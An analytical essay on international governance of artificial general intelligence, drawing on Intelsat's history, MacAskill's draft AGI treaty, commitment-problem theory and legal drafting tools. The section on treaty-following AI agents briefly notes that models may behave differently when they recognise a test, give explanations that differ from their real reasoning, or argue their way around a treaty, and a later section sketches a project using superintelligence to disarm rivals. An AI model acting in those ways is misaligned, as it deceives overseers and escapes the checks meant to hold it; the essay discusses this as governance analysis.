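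The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat. According to US State Department records, Soviet delegates at a meeting in Geneva in June 1964 objected to American majority control based on telephone traffic, and to letting existing members set the financial terms for countries that joined after the first six months. The Americans replied that the country that had developed the technology would inevitably have the most influence at first. Abram Chayes, then the State Department's legal adviser, had recommended delaying the meeting until June so that the talks with Europe would be well advanced. The Soviet Union therefore had little chance of changing the terms. In 1971 it founded a rival organisation, Intersputnik, which remained small.

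### The renegotiation

The interim agreement required a report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969. The United States then had three months to call a conference, and the parties were to aim for new terms by 1 January 1970. The United States circulated its own draft in October 1967, according to *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers*. The report was ready in December 1968, and the conference opened in February 1969.

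Intelsat had some 69 members by the time of the talks, a participant recalled in an interview for the COMSAT History Project. The members wanted an international organisation that the United States did not dominate. The conference met again in 1970 and made progress after Japan and Australia offered a compromise. Governments agreed on a text in May 1971.

One dispute was about regional satellites, which would take traffic from the global system. In a memo held by the US National Archives, an American official recommended that Comsat vote against allowing them without the approval of Intelsat's governing body. Comsat also worried that the American government might launch such satellites for Europe. In reply, *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)* explained that the talks with Europe followed an instruction from the president. The government had created Comsat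 to serve its foreign policy, and it was willing to bargain with the company's privileges when that policy required it. AI companies that hope to run an international project should expect their privileges to be treated the same way.

The new treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981), entered into force on 12 February 1973. It needed the approval of two-thirds of the interim members, holding two-thirds of the shares. The United States still had more than half the shares, so the new terms could not take effect without it.

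It gave up a good deal:

- No member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes on the Board of Governors, however much it used the system.
- A new Assembly, in which every state had one vote, considered general policy and approved amendments.
- Comsat would hand over management to an international director by early 1979.
- Members could set up separate international systems after consulting the Assembly, which could object to "significant economic harm" but could only make recommendations.

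The United States kept the headquarters in Washington and a management contract for Comsat during the transition. Contracts would go to the best bidder, which probably suited American manufacturers. The United States also kept a near-veto. Important Board decisions normally needed two-thirds of the votes, so a member with 40 per cent could block one unless all but three of the governors supported it. The United States therefore needed three allies to be sure of blocking a decision.

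Under the Intelsat agreement, an amendment ratified by 85 per cent of the member states bound every member, including those that had not ratified it. The United States accepted this rule, although nine years later Ronald Reagan rejected the seabed treaty partly because it contained a similar one. The stakes in Intelsat were lower, and a member could leave on three months' notice.

Votes and payments now followed actual use. If a country's share of the traffic rose from 2 to 4 per cent, it would pay twice as much and have roughly twice the votes, without anyone amending the treaty. Five or more small users from one region could still share a seat on the Board, whatever their combined investment.

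According to COMSAT's own history, 54 countries had approved the new terms in 1972. Another 32 ratified between March 1973 and July 1980, although some, such as West Germany and Italy, were already members. The People's Republic of China joined in August 1977, eight months after Taiwan's government withdrew.

### Why the United States kept its promise

The most likely reason is that the United States could not make the system work alone. A satellite link between New York and Paris earned nothing unless France allowed a ground station and sent calls through it, and France could use undersea cables instead. The American paper of February 1964 described European participation as desirable if the system was to be commercially viable. Since any member could leave at three months' notice, the United States might have lost some of its customers if it had broken its promise.

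The dates helped because they obliged the United States itself to call the conference. They did less to end the talks. The interim terms stayed in force until new ones replaced them, so the United States kept its majority for three years after the target date.

By the time the United States lost its majority in 1973, it had also obtained most of what it wanted. It had chosen satellites that stay above one point on the equator, which worked with simpler ground stations and so suited developing countries. The system reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Losing the majority therefore mattered less than it would have in 1965. Forethought notes that everyone had expected the American technological lead to shrink. A state whose lead was growing might be less willing to give up control.

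Intelsat is good evidence that a leading state may give up a majority it already holds, but weaker evidence that renegotiation attracts rivals. China joined after the terms improved, but Taiwan's departure was probably at least as important, and the Soviet Union had still not joined by 1980.

Intelsat's near-monopoly lasted little more than a decade. It faced competition from domestic satellites in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s. Reagan let American companies compete with it in 1984, and the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened in 1988. Intelsat had to charge everyone the same rates, so when competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, it had to cut them in poor ones too. With the Cold War over, the United States had less reason to subsidise goodwill, and the members privatised Intelsat in 2001. An AI authority could not limit dangerous training if it faced such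 competition.

### An Intelsat for artificial general intelligence

MacAskill sets out his own plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty in plain English. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task that people can do, and more cheaply. He wants a group of mostly democratic countries to build AGI together, and eventually superintelligence.

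The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of chips. Other countries could buy shares and join, as could companies worth more than $1 trillion, though companies would have no votes. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, hoping this would make China more willing to join.

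Members would train models with more than 10²⁷ FLOP only with the project's approval. They would also have to accept checks that such models could not do much of the work of AI research. The project would hire one or more companies to build its own models, with training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Countries outside the project would be in "good standing" if they kept to the same limit and did not attack members. They could then buy access to the project's models and would receive part of the profits. Members would refuse all AI-related trade with outside countries that were not in good standing.

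The limit on training runs in MacAskill's treaty is a thousand times higher than the one drafted by Scher and colleagues, who want nobody to build superintelligence. His treaty would let one group build it, with enough of a lead to pause when necessary. He accepts that larger training runs would bring AGI sooner, in return for more control over how it arrives.

To prevent the United States from seizing the results, MacAskill would place half the computing power in other founding countries. The project would encrypt the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and divide them among the founders. Nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Leaders of all the founding countries would also have access to shutdown switches for the data centres.

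The arrangement in MacAskill's draft would be temporary, and the parties would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. An expert committee could decide when AGI had arrived. Intelsat's agreement set a date for calling a conference and named the government responsible, but MacAskill's draft gives nobody that responsibility and has no rule for what happens if the talks fail.

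Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes this work as unfinished and says the group does not currently plan to continue it. MacAskill expects many of the details to be wrong. The series also includes an alternative in which the United States would pause frontier development for a month once AI reached defined abilities, and invite other countries to draft treaties during the pause.

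### Who could outvote the United States

The United States would own 52 per cent of the project and the eight other founders 15 per cent between them, with votes allocated according to ownership. The project would reserve 10 per cent for all countries in good standing and sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These are choosing the companies that build AGI, setting the values the AI must follow, deploying a model, publishing its weights and amending the treaty. The draft does not list changes to the 10²⁷ limit among them, so the United States could apparently raise or lower the limit for every member without anyone else's support.

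If every share carried a vote, the United States would need 14.7 more points for a major decision. The eight other founders have 15 points between them, just enough if they all agreed. If one refused, the United States would probably need votes from newer members. To block a major decision, the members other than the United States would need more than 33.3 of their 48 points, or about 70 per cent.

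But companies' shares would carry no votes, and it is unclear whether the 10 per cent reserved for countries outside the project would carry any. If the draft means two-thirds of the votes that members hold, the result depends on who buys the shares.

| Arrangement | American votes | Further votes the United States needs | Votes the others need to block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat in 1964, important decisions | 61 of 100 | 12.5 | More than 26.5 of 39 (68 per cent) |
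| The same, if the lower requirement applied after 60 days | 61 of 100 | 8.5 | More than 30.5 of 39 (78 per cent) |
| Intelsat's Board from 1973, at the 40 per cent cap | 40 of 100 | 26.7 | More than 33.3 of 60 (56 per cent) |
| AGI project, all shares voting | 52 of 100 | 14.7 | More than 33.3 of 48 (69 per cent) |
| AGI project, reserved shares not voting | 52 of 90 | 8 | More than 30 of 38 (79 per cent) |
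| AGI project, only the founders voting | 52 of 67 | None | Impossible |

In the last case, companies have bought all the shares on sale and the United States has 78 per cent of the votes. It could then make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty. MacAskill's summary of the plan would prevent this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions, so any four of the nine could block a decision. The draft treaty text omits this second condition, although the allies' influence may depend on it.

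### Objections to the plan

China, a pivotal state, would be outside the project at the start and could keep training frontier models. Under Forethought's plan, China would be invited to buy shares later, but even if it bought all 23 per cent on sale, it would need more than 10 further percentage points to block a major decision. It would also have to stop its companies from training above the limit unless they had permission from a body that the United States largely controlled. The Soviet Union rejected an American majority in 1964, when it was asked to give up much less.

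MacAskill argues that China could benefit without joining. If it stayed below the limit, it would get access to the models, part of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. This is better than offering outsiders nothing, but the promise would come from rivals who were about to become far more powerful, and China could not enforce it. Intersputnik stayed small partly because the Soviet Union was behind in the technology and had little international traffic. China has large AI companies and its own market, so its refusal to join would be more dangerous than the Soviet Union's was. The plan is therefore better suited to restraining the United States within an alliance than to ending its race with China.

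A second objection is that a single project would concentrate power. MacAskill shares this worry, and he also expects such a project to be more bureaucratic and perhaps less innovative than regulated private companies. He thinks a coalition would be safer than the United States acting alone, because each member would demand checks on the others. The draft would also forbid building an AI loyal to one country or person.

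The comparison with an American national project is persuasive, but the proposed checks might fail when they were most needed. Half the computers would be in the United States, and soldiers could occupy a data centre before anyone reached the switch. If any founder could use the switch alone, New Zealand could stop a project worth trillions of dollars, which the United States would be unlikely to accept. Requiring several founders to agree would prevent that, but they might act too late.

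Sharing also spreads the technology. Intelsat's members could use inventions from its jointly funded work without paying royalties, but only for the satellite system. The rule excluded rockets, which can also carry nuclear weapons, so the United States could share the satellites and keep the more dangerous technology to itself. With AGI, the useful technology is harder to separate from the dangerous technology, because the same model may design both medicines and weapons. Dividing the encrypted weights would help, since no founder could run the model from its own part. But the engineers would still learn how to build another model, and nine governments would have to keep the secret instead of one.

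No government is known to be asking for such a project either. The Nordic call of September 2026 did not propose one, and Donald Trump opposes global control of AI. A lack of foreign demand would not rule the project out, since the United States committed itself to a shared satellite system before consulting its partners. But it had a strong motive then, because it was competing with the Soviet Union for the goodwill of other countries. MacAskill hopes that shared costs, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips would give the United States a motive now. Its allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment.

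He thinks such threats would be plausible mainly if governments believed that AI was about to improve itself very rapidly. He considers that less likely than American leaders seeing AI as comparable to electricity or the internet. His best reply is that political opinion can change suddenly, and a detailed plan would then be useful. That justifies working on the plan, but it is not evidence that the United States would accept it.

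### Open shareholding instead of a treaty

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a looser arrangement in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Private companies would develop AGI under the laws of their home country, and people, funds and governments around the world could buy shares in them. A government could then share in the gains without building a competitor. If it paid $10 billion for 1 per cent of a company worth $1 trillion, its stake would be worth $200 billion if the company's value rose to $20 trillion.

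This model needs no new treaty, so it avoids the problem of ratification, and it is much closer to how companies already raise money. It could also include Chinese investors, if the American government allowed them to buy shares. Foreign ownership might give other countries some influence through shareholder votes and make them less afraid of being left behind.

Foreign shareholders would have little influence over the questions that an AI authority is meant to settle. Shareholders can replace directors only if they have enough votes, and founders of technology companies often keep control through special shares. The home government could also change the law or take over the company. In MacAskill's summary, by contrast, four allied governments could stop the release of a dangerous model even if the United States wanted to release it. Foreign shareholders might prefer to release it, since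 they would share in the profits.

Poor countries would also have little money to invest. MacAskill's plan would give them shares without payment, dividing half of the reserved 10 per cent equally among countries and the other half by population. With 190 countries in good standing, the equal half would give each about 0.026 per cent, or $2.6 billion if the project were worth $10 trillion. Governments could add a similar grant of shares to Bostrom's model.

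Open shareholding could spread the profits while a treaty limits what the companies may train. Shareholding alone would leave the companies racing one another and give owners in many countries a financial interest in the race.

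## Whether a promise to renegotiate holds when power shifts

The United States probably kept its promise to renegotiate Intelsat because its satellites earned little without other countries' ground stations and telephone traffic. A state that leads in AI may need its partners less every year. If its lead grows quickly, it could have little reason to offer anything at the promised talks. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a state cannot bind itself now to a promise that it will later have reason and power to break.

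### Why both sides can want a deal and still fail

Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), used the problem to explain why governments fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a settlement would. A rising state can offer its rival good terms today, but no court will make it keep them once it is stronger. The rival may therefore attack while it still can, to avoid having to accept poor terms later, even if it does not expect the rising state ever to attack.

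In Fearon's model, the commitment problem arises even though each state knows exactly how strong the other is and what it wants. Inspection can help governments that distrust each other's reports, but it cannot remove this problem. Accurate reports might only confirm that the other side is pulling ahead.

In a simple example of how much the future matters, two states can produce benefits worth 100 a year by cooperating on AI. If they separate now, rivalry wastes 10 of that each year and each state gets 45. If they cooperate, one becomes strong enough, from the second year, to secure 90 a year without the other's consent. It will then leave the weaker state no more than 10 a year.

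| Years | Weaker state's total if it separates now | Most it can get by joining | First-year payment it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 | 110 | 80 |
| 3 | 135 | 120 | 115 |
| 6 | 270 | 150 | 220 |

Over two years, a deal is possible if the weaker state takes at least 80 of the first 100, and the stronger state still does better than by separating. Over three years, the first payment would have to exceed the 100 available. Over six years, the weaker state would give up 270 by joining and receive at most 150. An equal split would give each state 300 over the six years, which both would prefer to 270, but nobody would believe the stronger state's promise to keep paying 50 a year when it could pay 10.

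*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives the general rule that cooperation fails if the amount the rising state can secure for itself grows from one period to the next by more than the two states gain from cooperating. Powell counts both amounts over the whole future. In the example, if the states are patient and have a long future, this means comparing a rise of 45 a year with a gain of 10, so cooperation fails. If the rising state could secure only 53 instead of 90, it could leave its partner 47, and the partner would join.

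The promise is easier to believe when a breakdown would destroy more. If separating destroyed half of the 100, each state could secure only 25 at first, and even a state sure of winning later could secure only 50. That stronger state would have reason to leave its partner the other 50, so the weaker state could safely join.

The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing army, and Russia could not have credibly promised to stay out of the Balkans once it was stronger. But Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, since the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. He thinks it made them more willing to risk war.

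### What a fast-growing lead would do to an AI agreement

Suppose the United States asks other countries to stop training frontier models in return for a share of the profits and a new treaty in ten years. If American AI improves slowly, those countries can restart their own programmes if they dislike the terms. If it improves very quickly, they may never catch up, and the new treaty will give them only what the United States then chooses to offer. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article about AI systems designed to obey treaties, raises the concern that a leading state could abandon its promises to share AI's benefits once it was far ahead.

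How serious the problem is depends on what weaker states can do today. China can keep racing, the Netherlands can withhold chipmaking machines, and a government could also attack. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state builds superintelligence, and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war. That is possible, but a war between nuclear powers would be so destructive that it might not be worth fighting even to prevent a large shift in power. Racing is far less destructive than war, so the more likely result is that a state refuses to join and trains its own models.

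Many countries can neither race nor withhold anything important, so the leader has little reason to promise them much. If, from the start, the weaker state in the example could secure only 10 and the stronger one 90, an equal split would give the stronger state 40 less a year.

The case looks better if nobody knows who will lead. Two equally matched states might each have an even chance of ending up with 90 or 10. A guaranteed 50 has the same average value without the risk of getting only 10, so cautious governments should want it. In *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, O'Keefe points out that the prospect of radical change gives people a reason to make agreements beforehand. That prospect also makes the agreements harder to write, because nobody can list all the situations they will have to cover.

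Insurance of this kind works only while the outcome is uncertain to both sides. If both governments think they have a 70 per cent chance of leading, each expects 66 on average, so a guaranteed 50 is unattractive unless they strongly fear losing. Donald Trump already says that the United States leads by a year or more, while China reportedly believes it can catch up. Uncertainty also helps only to get the agreement signed. Once one state has taken the lead, it gains 40 a year by breaking the agreement, whatever it thought when it signed.

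### Shared chips and divided models

The weaker states would not need to trust the leader as much if they held some of its power themselves. Fearon observes that a rising state may want to give away or limit the sources of its new strength to avoid being attacked. Similarly, a European power that gained territory sometimes let the others make compensating gains.

For AI, the equivalent would be to place data centres in partner countries or divide a model's encrypted weights among several governments, as William MacAskill proposes for an international project. In the six-year example, the agreement becomes barely possible if shared control lets the weaker state claim 34 a year instead of 10. The weaker state would still need the whole 100 in the first year.

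Old chips and weights may lose that value quickly. A leader with better engineers, or with AI that does the engineers' work, could build new data centres at home and train another model. The partners would then control a system that the leader no longer needed. They would need shared control of each new generation, and the leader would have to agree to it every time.

Handing over the sources of power can create a second commitment problem. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands near Leningrad, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to demand more. A government that received a large stock of advanced chips might likewise use them to bargain for the rest. Powell reports Fearon's later result that concessions need not lead to war if each changes the balance of power only slightly. Chips could be handed over in small batches, but model weights are harder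 to transfer gradually because a government with a complete copy can run the model.

### Payment now and dependence later

A leader could pay its partners before its lead grows, so that less depends on promises it could later break. But it can pay only what it has, and in the six-year example the weaker state needs 220 in the first year, while cooperation produces 100. If the leader borrowed the other 120, its lenders would face the same problem, because they would have to trust it to repay them when it no longer had to. Paying early is also risky for the leader, because a partner might accept the money and then restart its own AI programme.

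Prepayment therefore suits short agreements, or cases where the lead is likely to grow only modestly. It also works better with useful things the recipient can keep, such as hospitals and power stations, than with shares in an AI project, because a share is itself a promise about what the project will pay.

Keeping the leading country dependent on its partners is closer to what worked in Intelsat. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) suggests that other countries might preserve a balance of power by threatening to withhold essential parts for making semiconductors. The leader would then have a continuing reason to keep its promises, because its partners could respond to a breach without going to war.

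The threat to stop chip deliveries is weaker than it looks, because chips already in a data centre would keep working. A leader could also stockpile parts before breaking the agreement, and would have strong reason to use its AI to design replacements. Partners would therefore have to act early, perhaps before they were sure of a breach. The agreement could keep the threat effective by limiting stockpiles and domestic substitutes, but the leader would then have to accept staying vulnerable.

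One proposal in Forethought's series on international AI projects aims to slow the shift in power. An international project would restrict AI's ability to do AI research but leave more helpful abilities, such as forecasting, free to develop. If this worked, governments would have time to adjust their bargain. The proposal's author is unsure whether engineers can separate these abilities.

### What legal drafting can do

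O'Keefe describes legal tools that let parties postpone some decisions until they know more, while binding themselves now to respect the result. With one such tool, an option, the United States could grant Brazil the right to buy 1 per cent of an AI project at today's price at any time in the next twenty years. Brazil would not have to predict the project's value, and the United States could not lawfully withdraw the offer if the value rose.

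Another tool is a vague standard that someone applies later, such as a duty to keep a bargain's "economic equilibrium". Parties can also refer a dispute to arbitrators or technical experts. In an AI agreement, they might decide whether a new model counted as general AI, or how much a partner should receive from it.

A duty to renegotiate is much weaker when the agreement does not specify what happens if talks fail. According to O'Keefe, some tribunals have held that parties who must negotiate do not have to agree, so failing to reach a deal does not breach the duty. He also warns that a party whose alternatives have worsened may get worse terms than before. He proposes setting the consequence of failure in advance, such as a heavy penalty for the advantaged party if talks collapse. The United Nations Charter set no such consequence, and the review it promised never took place.

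A treaty could fine the leader 50 a year if it fails to agree on fair new terms. In the example, this would remove the leader's reason to keep 90 instead of 50, but someone has to collect the fine. A court can seize the property of a company that loses an arbitration, but a government with overwhelming power may simply ignore the award. The partners could ask the leader to deposit the money abroad beforehand, but then the penalty could be no larger than the deposit.

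O'Keefe cites contracts that did not survive a change of power. Foreign companies had obtained extremely favourable investment terms in colonies, and newly independent governments demanded new terms. Most readers will sympathise with those governments, which is a reason not to treat every broken agreement as an injustice. The case still shows that a signed contract does little to protect a party once the circumstances that gave it bargaining power have ended.

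Legal terms are useful mainly alongside other remedies. If the rule is precise, all the partners know when to stop supplying parts or refuse to unlock a model, so the leader has less chance to divide them by arguing about whether it has broken its promise.

### AI agents built to obey a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that carry out their government's instructions except where this would violate a particular treaty. A leading state might one day depend on millions of such agents for administration, research and war, and its government could not then easily break the treaty.

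Before acting, such an agent would look for treaty clauses that its task might breach. It would interpret them, consult any rulings by a body the treaty set up, and estimate the risk of a violation. If the risk was above an agreed level, it would refuse the task and could suggest a lawful alternative. *Law-Following AI 3* predicts that agents that obey the law would make people more willing, before general AI exists, to sign agreements that others must carry out once it does. It concedes that these agreements would probably not be watertight.

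AI models already have some of the necessary legal skill. When researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, a mock international court for law students, judges gave them average to superior scores. The judges praised the organisation and clarity but found the legal analysis weak. In another test, Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that AI models could describe the correct way to establish a rule of customary law but did not follow it, relying instead on a general search of the literature.

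An agent's explanation may differ from the process that produced its decision. Models can also behave well when they recognise a test and differently at other times. A very capable agent might justify a breach so skilfully that human lawyers could not find the flaw in its argument. It might even reason that a treaty binds states, not software. The article suggests closing that loophole by naming the agents in the treaty, but accepts that current AI systems are too unreliable for the scheme as a whole.

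Even perfectly obedient agents would not solve the main commitment problem if the leader could replace them. Its government could retrain the agents, give the forbidden work to agents outside the scheme, or lawfully withdraw from the treaty. The article focuses on agents that states deploy and leaves open how withdrawal should work. To prevent evasion, other governments would need to be able to check which agents were running everywhere and veto changes to them. That would require the same inspection and shared physical control that the agents were supposed to make less necessary.

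The scheme is more promising where a breach is easy to see. If agents had to transfer a fixed payment every month, the other party would soon notice a missed one. But if a hospital protected by the treaty suffered a cyberattack, it might be unclear whether AI agents were involved, let alone whose they were. A ban on secret AI research inside a government network would also be hard to check.

### Could the first project become a world government?

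MacAskill and Hadshar argue that power could shift so far that the first project to build general AI becomes a de facto world government. In their scenario, the project's governing board decides whom its AI obeys. The AI then improves itself so quickly that the project has superintelligence before anyone else can respond. The board could use it to automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop them from developing a rival system.

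Each step is open to doubt. The board controls the AI only if engineers can make it obedient, which MacAskill and Hadshar assume. Even then, the people who run the computers might take control from the board. Rapid improvement could stall for lack of chips, electricity or experiments. An army also needs factories, which other governments might see and attack before the army was ready. MacAskill and Hadshar accept that nobody knows how fast or concentrated the change would be, and that competitors might catch up quickly, but they claim the scenario is likely enough to plan for.

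If it did happen, it would be the worst case for any promise to renegotiate, because the leader could disarm weaker states with few losses and the prospect of heavy losses in a war would no longer protect them.

MacAskill and Hadshar think the danger makes it more desirable for a coalition of democracies to run the first project. In their rough calculation, if each leader has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to rule as an autocrat, and four leaders would all have to agree, the chance that all four want to is 0.16 per cent. This assumes that the four act independently, but allied leaders may respond to the same crisis in the same way, and one with most of the computers might not need the other three. In the comments on their note, Ebenezer Dukakis asks for a system that could survive many simultaneous failures, especially those with a common cause. Another reader expects officials to use a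 government's AI for their own benefit, and would rather spread training across many small computers.

A coalition might also be harder for outsiders to restrain. If it included every important chip supplier, China could not threaten to cut off its supply of parts. MacAskill and Hadshar therefore want outsiders to receive large benefits and believable assurances about their sovereignty. However, a shift in power this large would make any assurance hard to believe.

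They also advise the coalition to make its terms explicitly temporary, because nobody knows how to design a good world government and people could do it better later, with more experience and help from advanced AI. In the meantime, each country would have a fixed share of the votes, so that none could gain control by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. They acknowledge that fixed shares could eventually become very unfair.

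Following this advice would give members time to learn more, but it could weaken the bargaining position of most of them. MacAskill's separate draft treaty allows up to five years after general AI arrives to agree on permanent terms. By then, members might understand the technology much better, but all except the leader might have lost the means to insist on anything. Negotiating earlier would preserve their bargaining power, but they would have to decide with less information.

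Before the project begins, the coalition's members could settle who controls the computers, what share each country receives and which terms apply if later talks fail. They could leave questions that depend on experience, such as how to use the new systems in courts or schools, for those talks. A leader with overwhelming power could still break the initial terms, but it could not get its way merely by letting the talks fail.
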